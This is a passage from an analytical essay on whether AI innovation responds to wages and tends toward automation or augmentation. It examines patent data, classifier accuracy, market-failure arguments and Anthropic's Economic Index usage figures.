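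AI can also replace high-skill work, which may reverse the second result. Suppose an AI tool replaces a programmer who earns $100,000. Another programmer on the same pay spends 30 per cent of their time checking its work, and computing costs $10,000. The saving is $60,000. A 1 per cent pay rise for programmers adds $1,000 to the salary saved and $300 to the cost of checking, so the saving grows by $700, or 1.2 per cent. Higher pay for programmers encourages automation here because the tool replaces more of their work than it creates.

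The signs the theory originally predicted would still apply to software that replaces call-centre staff and needs programmers to maintain it. A study that pooled all AI patents might find no response to high-skill wages, even if both kinds of invention responded strongly in opposite directions.

Programmers' pay is also part of the cost of inventing AI. In the example, a 10 per cent raise makes the tool about 12 per cent more valuable to customers. If programmers' pay were the entire cost of the research, inventing the tool would also cost 10 per cent more, and most of the extra incentive would disappear. But AI companies also spend heavily on computing. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments alone at roughly $800 billion. The offset is therefore probably much smaller, but it could still hide part of the response to wages.

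Inventors began to focus less on manual work long before modern AI. NBER's *Technological Advance and Labor Demand* (2026), a summary of research on two centuries of patents, reports that the share of new patents related to manual tasks fell between 1850 and 2010. The wages of low-skilled factory workers therefore became a less complete measure of the incentive to invent.

No study appears to have examined how AI patents respond to wages yet. The University of Zurich reports that Hémous and his co-authors have called for research into how rising high-skill wages affect recent automation technologies such as AI. Two other studies provide evidence on related questions.

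*Evidence on the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* (Carioli, Czarnitzki and Fernández, 2026) uses a survey of firms in Germany and finds that those short of skilled workers are more likely to adopt AI. If scarce skills make firms want AI, inventors have a reason to develop it. But the study doesn't cover invention. Adopting AI could also cause the shortage, if firms then struggle to find people who understand it.

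Research by Amrita Nain and Yan Wang, described in a Cato Institute brief, compares patenting by US firms before and after minimum-wage increases between 1987 and 2017, which averaged 13.4 per cent. Larger increases led to more automation patents and did not affect other patents. The same was true for firms in neighbouring counties on either side of a state border. Small firms in manufacturing and in the information sector accounted for the additional automation patents, so the response to wages is probably not limited to makers of factory equipment. However, the study identifies automation patents by words such as "automatic" and "robot", and the minimum wage affects the lowest-paid workers. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether lawyers' or programmers' pay affects AI patents.

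This condition mostly fails for AI, because the relevant wage differs from one product to the next. But this only makes the theory harder to test, because a researcher would have to work out which occupations each AI invention replaces and which it needs before choosing a wage to compare it with.

### What research costs in each direction

The theory does not strictly require equal research costs, but a difference in costs can raise automation's share of patents without any change in wages. With the values Acemoglu took from automation patents in 66 countries, a 10 per cent advantage in research productivity would raise the long-run ratio of automation to other technology by about 30 per cent. Without path dependence, the increase would be about 17 per cent.

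Tools that work with people are expensive to test. A developer could run the Automator's software on thousands of past repairs overnight, but testing the Assistant properly means finding mechanics and watching them use it. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that research with human participants is much slower and more expensive than a fixed test. They suggest using shared platforms, and testing first with AI models that imitate users and then with real people. But they warn that current imitations underrepresent fatigue, emotion and the variety of real users.

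Automation also has extra costs, because the Automator has to work without an expert who can spot its mistakes. Its developer may spend years on rare faults that a mechanic using the Assistant would recognise at once. It isn't clear which direction is cheaper overall.

Past automation can also change what it costs to invent AI. Cong, Lu and colleagues (2025) find in *Automation-Induced Innovation Shift* that firms more exposed to robots shift their inventing towards AI. The shift is larger at firms that generate more data or had done AI research before. Robots produce data that AI can learn from, and AI makes robots more useful. AI patents also take more work, so these firms spend more on research but get fewer patents at first. Cong and colleagues call this drop and later recovery in patents an innovation "J-curve".

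According to the 2024 version of the study, Cong and colleagues searched US listed companies' annual reports from 2004 to 2019 for words about using robots, leaving out words about selling them. They measured how close each company's patents were to AI, partly by tracing which patents cite each other. The shift was clearest for knowledge representation (storing facts in a form that software can reason with), planning and control, and hardware. AI patents involved larger teams and more of the inventors' labour.

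Companies that use robots may differ from others in many ways, so Cong and colleagues use demographic change in Europe to predict robot use. This would isolate the effect of robots only if ageing in Europe had no other effect on American firms' inventions. But under directed technical change, a shortage of workers in European factories gives an American company that sells to them more reason to invent labour-saving AI, whether or not it uses robots itself. Some of the estimated effect of robots could therefore come from scarce labour. The estimates for research spending are also suspiciously large, with a one standard deviation increase in robot exposure raising research spending relative to sales by 62.6 per cent.

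The study compares AI with other inventions, not automation with augmentation. A vision system that helps a robot pick up parts is an AI invention, but it may only improve a robot that replaced a worker years ago. The results therefore don't show that AI research is cheaper when it replaces people, though they do suggest that a company's existing robots and data influence what it invents next. In the model from the 2024 version, firms with more automated tasks direct more of their research towards those tasks, because new inventions work well with the robots they already have.

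This could make the effect of wages hard to find. If higher wages lead a factory to buy robots, and the data from the robots lead it to invent AI several years later, a study that allows only two years for patents to respond would miss the connection.

### The alleged market failures

The theory can hold even in a market where AI research takes the wrong direction. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the wrong direction mostly to incentives, and they distinguish the incentives of companies that buy AI from those of companies that develop it.

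Buyers may want to weaken a union, or to make workers easier to replace so that shareholders can keep more of the profits. This can be profitable for the company even when it lowers total output, for the reasons given in the argument about rents. Taxes that favour software over staff have a similar effect. Developers then build what these buyers want. Workers may also resist tools that require new skills, which gives companies another reason not to develop them.

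In all of these cases developers respond to profit, so the theory holds. The AGI ideology would make them respond less, and policies that work for one problem may therefore fail for the other. Equal taxes on labour and software, for example, would make replacing workers less attractive to a company that seeks profit, but would do little to change the plans of researchers who want AGI whatever it costs.

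Acemoglu and colleagues also consider less troubling explanations for why pro-worker tools are missing. The tools may be less profitable or not yet feasible. If they are missing only because developers think customers care only about costs, the market should eventually correct itself.

#### Is AI too unreliable to replace people?

A central part of their case is that AI is better suited to working with people than to replacing them. They argue that an automation tool has to be nearly flawless, while a tool that works with an expert can make mistakes because the expert can catch them. One of their examples is an AI-run vending machine that gave away PlayStations and stocked live fish.

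How reliable AI has to be depends on what mistakes cost. In the earlier contract review example, a worker costs $40 and the model uses $1 of computing. If each unnoticed mistake costs $500, a model that gets 10 per cent of contracts wrong costs an average of $51 per contract when used alone, more than the worker. Having someone check every contract for $10 and redo the bad ones for $40 lowers the average to $15. If the model gets 1 per cent wrong, using it alone costs $6 and checking costs $11.40. The two options cost the same at an error rate of about 2 per cent. But if a mistake costs only $50, even the model that gets 10 per cent wrong is cheaper without checking.

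Unreliable AI can still replace a lot of labour. In the example with the worse model and a human checker, the business spends $14 on labour per contract instead of $40. The checker needs expertise, as Acemoglu and colleagues would expect, but the business needs far fewer hours of expert work.

The essay appeared in February 2026, and AI has improved a great deal since. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. The claim that AI is too unreliable for much automation is no longer convincing in programming, where tests can catch many mistakes automatically. The essay itself predicts that AI will automate many core roles in coding, customer service and translation, so the disagreement is partly about how many other jobs are like these.

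Evidence on other office work is more mixed. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested three models available by mid-2026 on business questions. They scored an average of 0.88 on 114 questions relevant to economists and 0.83 on 117 relevant to procurement clerks. But the questions covered only two of economists' ten work activities and one of the clerks' ten, and answering a question is easier than doing a job unsupervised. The argument from unreliability remains strongest for hands-on work such as aircraft repair, and for decisions where a rare mistake has very serious consequences.

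Better AI also weakens one part of the case for market failure. If AI can't safely work alone, companies that try to replace people are passing up a better product, which suggests something may be wrong with their incentives. As AI gets more reliable, replacing people may simply be more profitable. The argument about rents still holds, because a reliable machine can save an employer more than it saves the economy.

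#### What is the market getting wrong?

The economist Joshua Gans finds the essay's definition of pro-worker AI close to contradictory. Under that definition, a technology must both expand what workers can do and make their expertise more valuable, but expertise is valuable largely because it is scarce. When schools taught everyone to read, literate people lost an advantage, but Gans doubts anyone would call universal education bad for workers. Yet the essay sees both benefits and drawbacks in tools that spread expertise.

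This is a fair criticism of the label, but a technology can meet the definition by increasing demand for a skill faster than the number of people who have it, as fibre-optic networks may have done for electricians. Gans's point that nobody can reliably predict such effects is harder to answer. An AI tool that helps teachers might lead schools to hire more of them, or it might let people with less training do the job.

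Gans also argues that economists who want to redirect a market should first identify what it fails to price, such as the pollution from fossil fuels. Gans acknowledges that the essay tries to do this for AI, but doesn't think its policy proposals clearly follow from its answer. This objection seems too harsh on the essay's arguments about rents and taxes, because the essay identifies a wrong price in each case and proposes tax reform to deal with one of them. The objection is stronger against the arguments about AGI and path dependence, which don't show that any price is wrong.

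Two recent theoretical papers offer more precise answers, both based on what workers spend. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), companies that automate ignore the sales other companies lose when laid-off workers spend less. Suppose ten firms serve the same town, and each can save $100,000 by replacing staff. Each firm's layoffs reduce the ten firms' combined profit by $150,000, or $15,000 each. A firm that automates is therefore $85,000 better off, so every firm does it. Each then loses $150,000 from the ten rounds of layoffs and ends up $50,000 worse off than if nobody had automated. Policymakers in this model would want less automation even if they cared only about profits.

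In *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), companies might choose automation or augmentation, depending on what they expect other companies to do. They can pay for automation as they use it, but augmentation requires them to reorganise, which is profitable only if they have enough customers. Suppose augmentation costs a design studio $100,000 up front and earns $50 per job, while automation costs nothing up front and earns $30 per job. Augmentation is more profitable if the studio gets more than 5,000 jobs. With 6,000 jobs, it would earn $200,000 from augmentation or $180,000 from automation. If other firms automate and their former staff spend less, the studio might get only 4,000 jobs. It would then earn $120,000 from automation or $100,000 from augmentation, so it would automate too.

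Both papers identify a specific failure, as Gans demands, but they are theoretical models, so they don't show that the failure is large. Their results depend on displaced workers having much less to spend, which is less likely if they quickly find new jobs at similar pay. In both models firms still choose whatever earns them the most, so AI developers who followed their customers' demand would be behaving as directed technical change predicts.

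## What patent records miss about the direction of AI innovation

Economists need a record of what AI developers invent to test whether those developers follow their customers' demand. Patents are a worse record of AI than of machinery. Suppose a company trains a model that finds faults in aircraft from photographs and engine noise. It could build the model into the Automator, the Assistant or both. Before an economist can count the invention, the company has to apply for a patent, the patent office has to publish the application, and a classifier has to identify it as AI-related. Airlines may then use the product in a way the patent doesn't describe.

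Patent records can understate automation's share of inventions and still give the right wage elasticity. Suppose companies make 50 automation inventions and 50 augmentation inventions, and patent 20 per cent of the automation inventions and 40 per cent of the augmentation inventions. Automation then accounts for 10 of the 30 patents, or 33 per cent, although it accounts for half of the inventions. But if a pay rise leads to 10 per cent more automation inventions, and companies still patent 20 per cent of them, automation patents also rise by 10 per cent. The elasticity will be wrong if wages also affect the proportion of inventions that companies patent, or if unpatented inventions respond to wages differently from patented ones.

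### Inventions that companies keep to themselves

The company may decide not to patent its fault-finding model. A patent would require it to publish how the model works, which competitors would struggle to find out if they could only send the model photographs and read its answers. Or it might describe the method in a research paper, which attracts researchers and makes it harder for anyone else to patent the idea. Some companies both publish and patent an idea. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most language models, in 2017, and Google also has a US patent on it.

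Nobody outside the leading AI companies knows what share of their inventions they patent, because outsiders cannot count the inventions kept secret. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) names IBM, Microsoft, Google and Amazon as examples of the large companies that dominate AI patenting in the United States, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. This does not prove that OpenAI and Anthropic patent little for their size, since both are young and the data end in 2023. But it means that patent counts mostly describe older companies, which may have different aims.

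Guidetti, Leoncini and Macaluso (2026), in *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity*, acknowledge that trade secrets matter but still consider patents especially informative about AI. They argue that patents give a timely signal of what companies are working on while a technology is still uncertain, and that companies need patents to control inventions with uses in many industries. This is a reasonable defence of using patents to compare countries or follow a field's growth, but it is less convincing for measuring the direction of innovation, because a company might patent most of its robotics research and hardly any of its language-model research.

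Secrecy probably hides a lot of automation that companies develop for their own use. A firm can keep quiet about software that does its own paperwork, and AI companies automate their own work on a large scale. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Anthropic was producing more code per person, and junior positions made up a smaller share of its technical hiring. A company can use such systems for years without selling or patenting them, so patents probably understate automation's share of in-house inventions. For products, the bias could go either way, because customers usually reach an AI model over the internet and cannot inspect it, whether it replaces their workers or assists them.

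Secrecy can also distort the measured response to wages. Suppose a company makes ten automation inventions a year and patents five. Wages rise by 10 per cent and it makes 11, but because each invention is now worth more, it patents 60 per cent of them, or 6.6 on average. Patents have risen by 32 per cent and inventions by only 10 per cent, so the measured elasticity is 3.2 when the true one is 1. Patents would instead understate the response if higher wages mainly led companies to automate their own offices and keep the software secret. Danzer and colleagues found no sign in patent citations that German firms had merely changed their filing habits, but manufacturers in the 1990s are a poor guide to how AI companies behave.

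### Software, delay and defensive patents

A company that applies for a patent on software may not get one. In *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that an abstract idea does not become eligible for a patent just because a computer carries it out. The European Patent Convention excludes computer programs "as such", although inventors can patent software that solves a technical problem. These rules don't prevent a company from patenting a new robot gripper, but a program that selects which invoices to pay is much closer to an abstract idea, even if it replaces more people.

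Patents record machines better than office software. The effect on automation's measured share of innovation is unclear, because the missing software includes tools that assist staff as well as tools that replace them. But inventors of software that is cheap to run should respond less to wages than inventors of expensive machines, so if much of this software is never patented, estimates from patents will overstate how strongly automation as a whole responds to wages.

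Applicants also adapt their wording to the rules. A lawyer might describe the invoice program as a system with a processor, a memory and a network connection to make it sound less abstract. A classifier that relies on the words in a patent therefore partly measures how lawyers write. If more lawyers write this way after a court ruling, the share of patents classified as automation may change even if companies' inventions don't.

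Patent records also lag behind innovation. Patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after the first filing. Granting the patent often takes longer, and researchers then need time to collect and analyse the data. The 2026 study by Guidetti and colleagues, for example, covers patents only up to 2019.

Recent patent counts for language technology can be misleading. Fang and colleagues count 7,930 US patents for natural language processing (software that handles human language) in 2020 and a moderate decline after that, even though language models became the centre of the AI industry in those years. The decline is partly because patents granted in 2021 and 2022 mostly describe work from before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. US patenting as a whole also fell after 2020. Some developers may have stopped patenting their language research, but the counts cannot show how many. In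 China, language patents grew much faster after 2020 than before.

An out-of-date share can also be biased if patent offices take longer over some kinds of invention than others. Suppose companies file 100 automation applications and 100 others in a year, and the office has granted 40 of the automation patents and 60 of the others when an economist collects the data. Automation's share appears to be 40 per cent instead of 50. Dating inventions by when the patent is granted can also bias the estimated response to wages towards zero. An economist may find no response two years after a pay rise because the applications are still waiting.

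Companies also file patents they never intend to use. A large portfolio discourages competitors from suing, because the company can sue them back, and helps in licensing negotiations. These patents have little to do with wages, so they make patenting appear less responsive to wages, just as mislabelled patents do. Defensive filing raises automation's share of patents if companies expect more lawsuits over automation technology than over other inventions, and lowers it if they expect fewer.

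Giving more weight to valuable patents helps with this, but it changes what economists measure. Fang and colleagues estimate a patent's value from how the owner's share price reacts to news of it. AI patents were worth more than other patents in both the United States and China, and the premium was larger for machine learning and language than for hardware, so weighting by value would give software more weight. But the method works only for listed companies, and share prices reflect what investors expect the owner to earn. For a machine that replaces well-paid workers, those earnings may include pay that the workers lose.

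### Finding the AI patents

Neither the US nor the Chinese patent office has an official category for AI, so researchers have to identify the patents themselves. Many use the US patent office's AI Patent Dataset, released in 2023, which covers about 15.4 million patents and published applications from 1976 to 2023. The office's researchers labelled a sample by hand in eight fields, such as vision, speech and planning, and trained a neural network to sort the rest.

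Fang and colleagues report that 40.5 per cent of the patents this network flags are really about AI (its precision), and that it finds 37.5 per cent of real AI patents (its recall). For every 100 real AI patents, it therefore finds 37.5 and wrongly flags about 55 others. Most of the patents it flags are not about AI, even though their total, about 93, is close to the true count. Its accuracy of 87 per cent is not reassuring, because most patents have nothing to do with AI, and a program that never flagged anything would score about as well.

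Fang and colleagues built a replacement from PatentSBERTa, a language model already trained on patent text. They trained it further on four-fifths of the patent office's hand-labelled examples and tested it on the rest, where its precision was 97.0 per cent and its recall 91.3 per cent. They dropped one field, evolutionary computation, because it had only 128 labelled examples. The new classifier identified 876,668 AI patents among the 7.7 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2023, or about 11 per cent. In 2023, AI made up 21.2 per cent of US patents and 20.5 per cent of Chinese ones.

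They also checked the classifier against citations, on the assumption that real AI inventions build on other AI inventions. For two groups of patents, A and B, they calculated

preference of A for B = (share of A's outside citations that go to B) / (B's share of all patents outside A).

If 30 per cent of group A's citations to other groups go to group B, and B makes up 10 per cent of the patents outside A, A's preference for B is 3. The strength of the link between the two groups is the average of this figure and B's preference for A. Patents that only the new classifier flagged had much stronger links to the patents both classifiers flagged than patents that only the office's network flagged did. In most fields, the vocabulary of the new classifier's patents was also closer to that of the patents both flagged.

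The new classifier is clearly better, but the comparison overstates its advantage. The reported figures imply that roughly a quarter of its test patents were about AI, against about 11 per cent of the office's, and the same error rates give higher precision when a larger share of patents is about AI. The new classifier seems to flag about 1 per cent of non-AI patents by mistake. On a sample with 11 per cent AI, its precision would be about 92 per cent, and in decades when only 5 per cent of patents were about AI, about one flag in six would be wrong. Fang and colleagues also train and test on the office's training labels, despite criticising their errors, so their 97 per cent partly measures agreement with labels they distrust. The office's figures may not describe the latest version of its dataset either, because its researchers updated it without reporting new test results.

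Patents that the office's network wrongly flags as AI can raise or lower automation's measured share. Suppose 30 per cent of real AI patents replace workers. If only 10 per cent of the wrongly flagged patents do so, the dataset will show a share of 0.405 × 30 + 0.595 × 10, or 18 per cent. If the wrongly flagged patents are mostly ordinary automation software, and half of them replace workers, it will show 42 per cent. Researchers then have to decide which of the flagged patents automate work, and the methods for doing that give widely different results.

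Patents included by mistake have a more predictable effect on the estimated wage response, which they make too small. If real AI automation patents have an elasticity of 3 and the mistaken ones do not respond to wages, a set in which 40.5 per cent are real will have an elasticity of about 1.2. Missing patents distort the estimate less, provided the network misses about the same fraction every year. Fang and colleagues warn that studies using AI patents to explain something else, such as a firm's productivity, also tend to find effects that are too small.

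### The same tool in different workplaces

Even a correctly identified AI patent may not reveal the direction of innovation, because the buyer determines that later. Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate this with two tools for low-paid workers. Empowerment Companion is an AI assistant for cleaners, which a start-up developed with a social enterprise that employs people with disabilities. It reads work orders, guides each cleaner through the tasks, shows how to handle problems such as a stubborn grease stain, and uses a camera to check that the work meets the contract. Amazon uses its Flex app to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers.

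Acemoglu and colleagues guess that Companion and Flex use much the same technology and differ in "intention rather than technology". They regard Companion as potentially pro-worker because its purpose is to support cleaners' independence, and Flex as a tool for control. They admit that employers might eventually find it more profitable to use Companion like Flex.

The distinction between augmentation and automation also doesn't quite capture how these tools differ. Both do work that a supervisor used to do, such as giving instructions and checking results, so a patent classifier could reasonably label both as automation for supervisors. That label would be correct, but it wouldn't show whether the cleaners and drivers were better off.

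An important use of a technology sometimes appears years after the underlying invention. In 2024 a Chinese delivery platform added a tool that converts between speech and text so that couriers with hearing impairments could phone customers. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research showing that these couriers had received worse customer reviews than other couriers, and that the tool closed the gap. Apple had introduced its voice assistant, Siri, in 2011, and a speech recognition patent from that time could have led to the couriers' tool, to software that replaces call-centre staff, or to both.

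Patent examiners face the same uncertainty in their own jobs. The US patent office has a search tool called More Like This, which finds documents similar to one the examiner has already chosen. By June 2024, almost 80 per cent of examiners had used at least one of the office's AI search features. The same tool augments examiners' work if they spend the time saved on more thorough comparisons, but the office may need fewer examiners if it gives each of them more applications instead.

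The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argue that automating one worker's task can augment another worker. Ride-hailing apps, for example, automated navigation, which had depended on experienced taxi drivers' knowledge of streets and routes, and augmented newcomers by letting almost any adult with a car and a phone do the job. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, employment of taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States rose by about 60 per cent between 2000 and 2018, while their average pay fell relative to the rest of the economy.

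Autor and colleagues' method can label a patent as both automation and augmentation, but it applies these labels to whole occupations. Here the people who lost and the people who gained had the same occupation, so the method could not distinguish them. It might work better for the aircraft Automator, which replaces mechanics' expertise but makes pilots' time more valuable because they spend less of it on the ground.

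Patent records misstate automation's share of AI innovation, but it is unclear whether they make it too high or too low. The measured response to wages is probably too small. When pay rises, a company that already uses a general AI model can give it more of its staff's work within weeks, without any new patent. An economist like Salter would call this substitution, since the model already existed. But the company may also have to work out a new way of organising the job, which is an innovation by most definitions and rarely leads to a patent application.

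*Working with AI*, a November 2026 Anthropic report that shares its title with the earlier study of AI conversations, draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved changing roles and workplaces to suit AI.

Wilmers and colleagues found that the agents that reduced the need for junior programmers also created a new kind of work for other employees at Anthropic. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so they built tools to monitor the agents instead.

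### What people do with Claude

Since patents lose track of AI before anyone uses it, some researchers look directly at use. The best-known data come from Anthropic's Economic Index, which classifies samples of Claude conversations into five patterns. Two of them count as automation:

- *Directive*: the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little discussion.
- *Feedback loop*: the user hands over a task and sends the result back for changes, for example to make an email more casual.

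The other three count as augmentation:

- *Task iteration*: the user and Claude work on the task together.
- *Validation*: the user asks Claude for feedback on their own work.
- *Learning*: the user asks Claude to explain something.

The table shows the shares for Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, from the company's January 2026 report (Anthropic, 2026). The 52 per cent that Kulveit and colleagues cite is the figure for November 2025.

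| Month | Automation | Directive conversations alone | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 27% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 49% | 39% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 32% | 52% |

The majority of use switched between automation and augmentation twice in less than a year, too quickly for patents to show. Anthropic suggests that new product features, such as persistent memory, may have encouraged people to collaborate more with AI in late 2025.

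Whether automation or augmentation is more common also depends on which customers one counts. Businesses can connect Claude to their own software through its API. Anthropic's September 2025 report classified 77 per cent of this business use as automation, against about 50 per cent of use on Claude.ai. If the two channels carried equal amounts of work, about 63 per cent of all use would be automated. The Claude.ai figures, which people quote more often, therefore understate how much of Claude's use is automated.

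Trends within each channel can also mislead. In the March 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) found that augmentation had risen slightly in both channels by February, and that automation had fallen sharply in the API. But programming tasks were also moving from chat to the API, where users automate more. Suppose each channel handles 100 tasks. In chat, users automate 12 of 20 programming tasks and 32 of 80 other tasks. In the API, they automate 80 of 100. The programming tasks then move to the API, where users automate 14 of the 20. Automation falls from 44 to 40 per cent in chat and from 80 to 78 per cent in the API, but rises from 62 to 63 per cent overall. Such a shift could explain part of what Anthropic found, but probably not all of the sharp fall in the API.

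The answer also depends on how researchers group the five patterns. Jadhav and Danve (2026), in *The AI Skills Shift*, used the index's data on 3,364 tasks and concluded that 78.7 per cent of interactions were augmentation. That figure includes feedback loops (32.5 per cent), which Anthropic classes as automation. Under Anthropic's grouping, augmentation falls to 46.2 per cent and automation becomes the majority.

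In February 2026, 42 per cent of Claude.ai conversations were personal and another 12 per cent were coursework, so fewer than half were for work. A request for a recipe can count as automation without affecting any cook's employment.

The latest update to the index, from June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), compares chat and Cowork, a product for longer tasks, with Claude Code, a product built mainly for programming. It rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code. About two-thirds of this gap arose because people delegated more to Claude Code on the same kinds of task. To produce a blog post, people typically went through 13 rounds of discussion in chat or Cowork but gave a single instruction in Claude Code.

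The gap was still 0.26 points among people who used the same model, Sonnet. Product design therefore seems to affect direction even when the underlying research is the same, although people may also choose Claude Code because they want to delegate.

Counting each conversation equally probably understates automation. People delegate most when producing things such as apps and websites, which also tend to use the most computing (the correlation is 0.68 in chat and Cowork), so an index weighted by computing would count these uses more heavily. However, users take 1.53 times as many turns in conversations about the work of better-paid occupations as in those about the lowest-paid, which Anthropic interprets as a sign of augmentation.

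A user's involvement in a conversation with Claude doesn't show whether anyone keeps their job. A translator who asks Claude to translate a page has automated one of her tasks but may be busier than before. A manager who spends an hour improving a report with Claude may no longer need the assistant who used to write it, yet the index counts that hour as augmentation. In a survey of about 9,700 users, those who automated the most were also the most optimistic about how AI would affect their pay and job security. Their optimism may be justified, or it may just reflect enthusiasm for AI.

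### What companies tell investors and statisticians

Earnings calls, in which executives of listed companies discuss their results with investors, give another view of how companies use AI. Researchers can compare how often executives mention AI alongside lower staffing costs with how often they mention it alongside new products or better-equipped staff. These statements appear within weeks of each quarter's end, much sooner than patents. But executives choose their words for investors. If investors reward lower costs, executives have a reason to credit AI with job cuts they would have made anyway, which would make AI seem to replace more workers than it does. Executives who fear bad publicity over layoffs have a reason to talk about helping staff instead. Small and private companies also do not hold these calls.

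Official surveys cover a much wider range of firms. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. Economists at the Bureau reported in 2024 that firms using AI often had it perform tasks that workers used to do, but that few had reduced employment as a result. Only the survey's more detailed questions are relevant here, because a yes-or-no question about use doesn't distinguish automation from augmentation. A firm where one employee uses a chatbot gives the same answer as a firm that has automated its whole call centre. Managers may also overlook people they would have hired without AI, and the interviews with Claude's customers suggest that much of the effect on jobs has come from this reduced hiring.

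Guidetti and colleagues point out that economists usually measure robots by how many firms install and AI by how many patents inventors file. Comparisons of AI with earlier automation therefore need to account for the stage each measure describes. Robots may look more clearly labour-saving than AI partly because economists observe them after employers have decided how to use them.

Usage data cannot replace patents as evidence of what inventors aimed at. Suppose a developer spends $90 million on the AMT Assistant and $10 million on the Automator, and airlines then buy nine Automators for every Assistant. Judging by sales, AI for aircraft maintenance would appear to be mostly automation, although nine-tenths of the research money went to augmentation.

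A change in use may not reflect a change in research either. If lawyers can draft a contract in 30 minutes but need 31 to check an AI's draft, none will use the AI. A small improvement that cuts the checking time to 29 minutes could persuade all of them to use it, even though the developer's research hardly changed.

When lawyers' pay rises, data on AI use cannot distinguish new inventions from wider use of AI already on sale. Data on robot purchases have the same limitation. Developers will probably notice the extra sales and invest in response, so data on use may be a better guide to what they invent next than to what they were trying to invent before.
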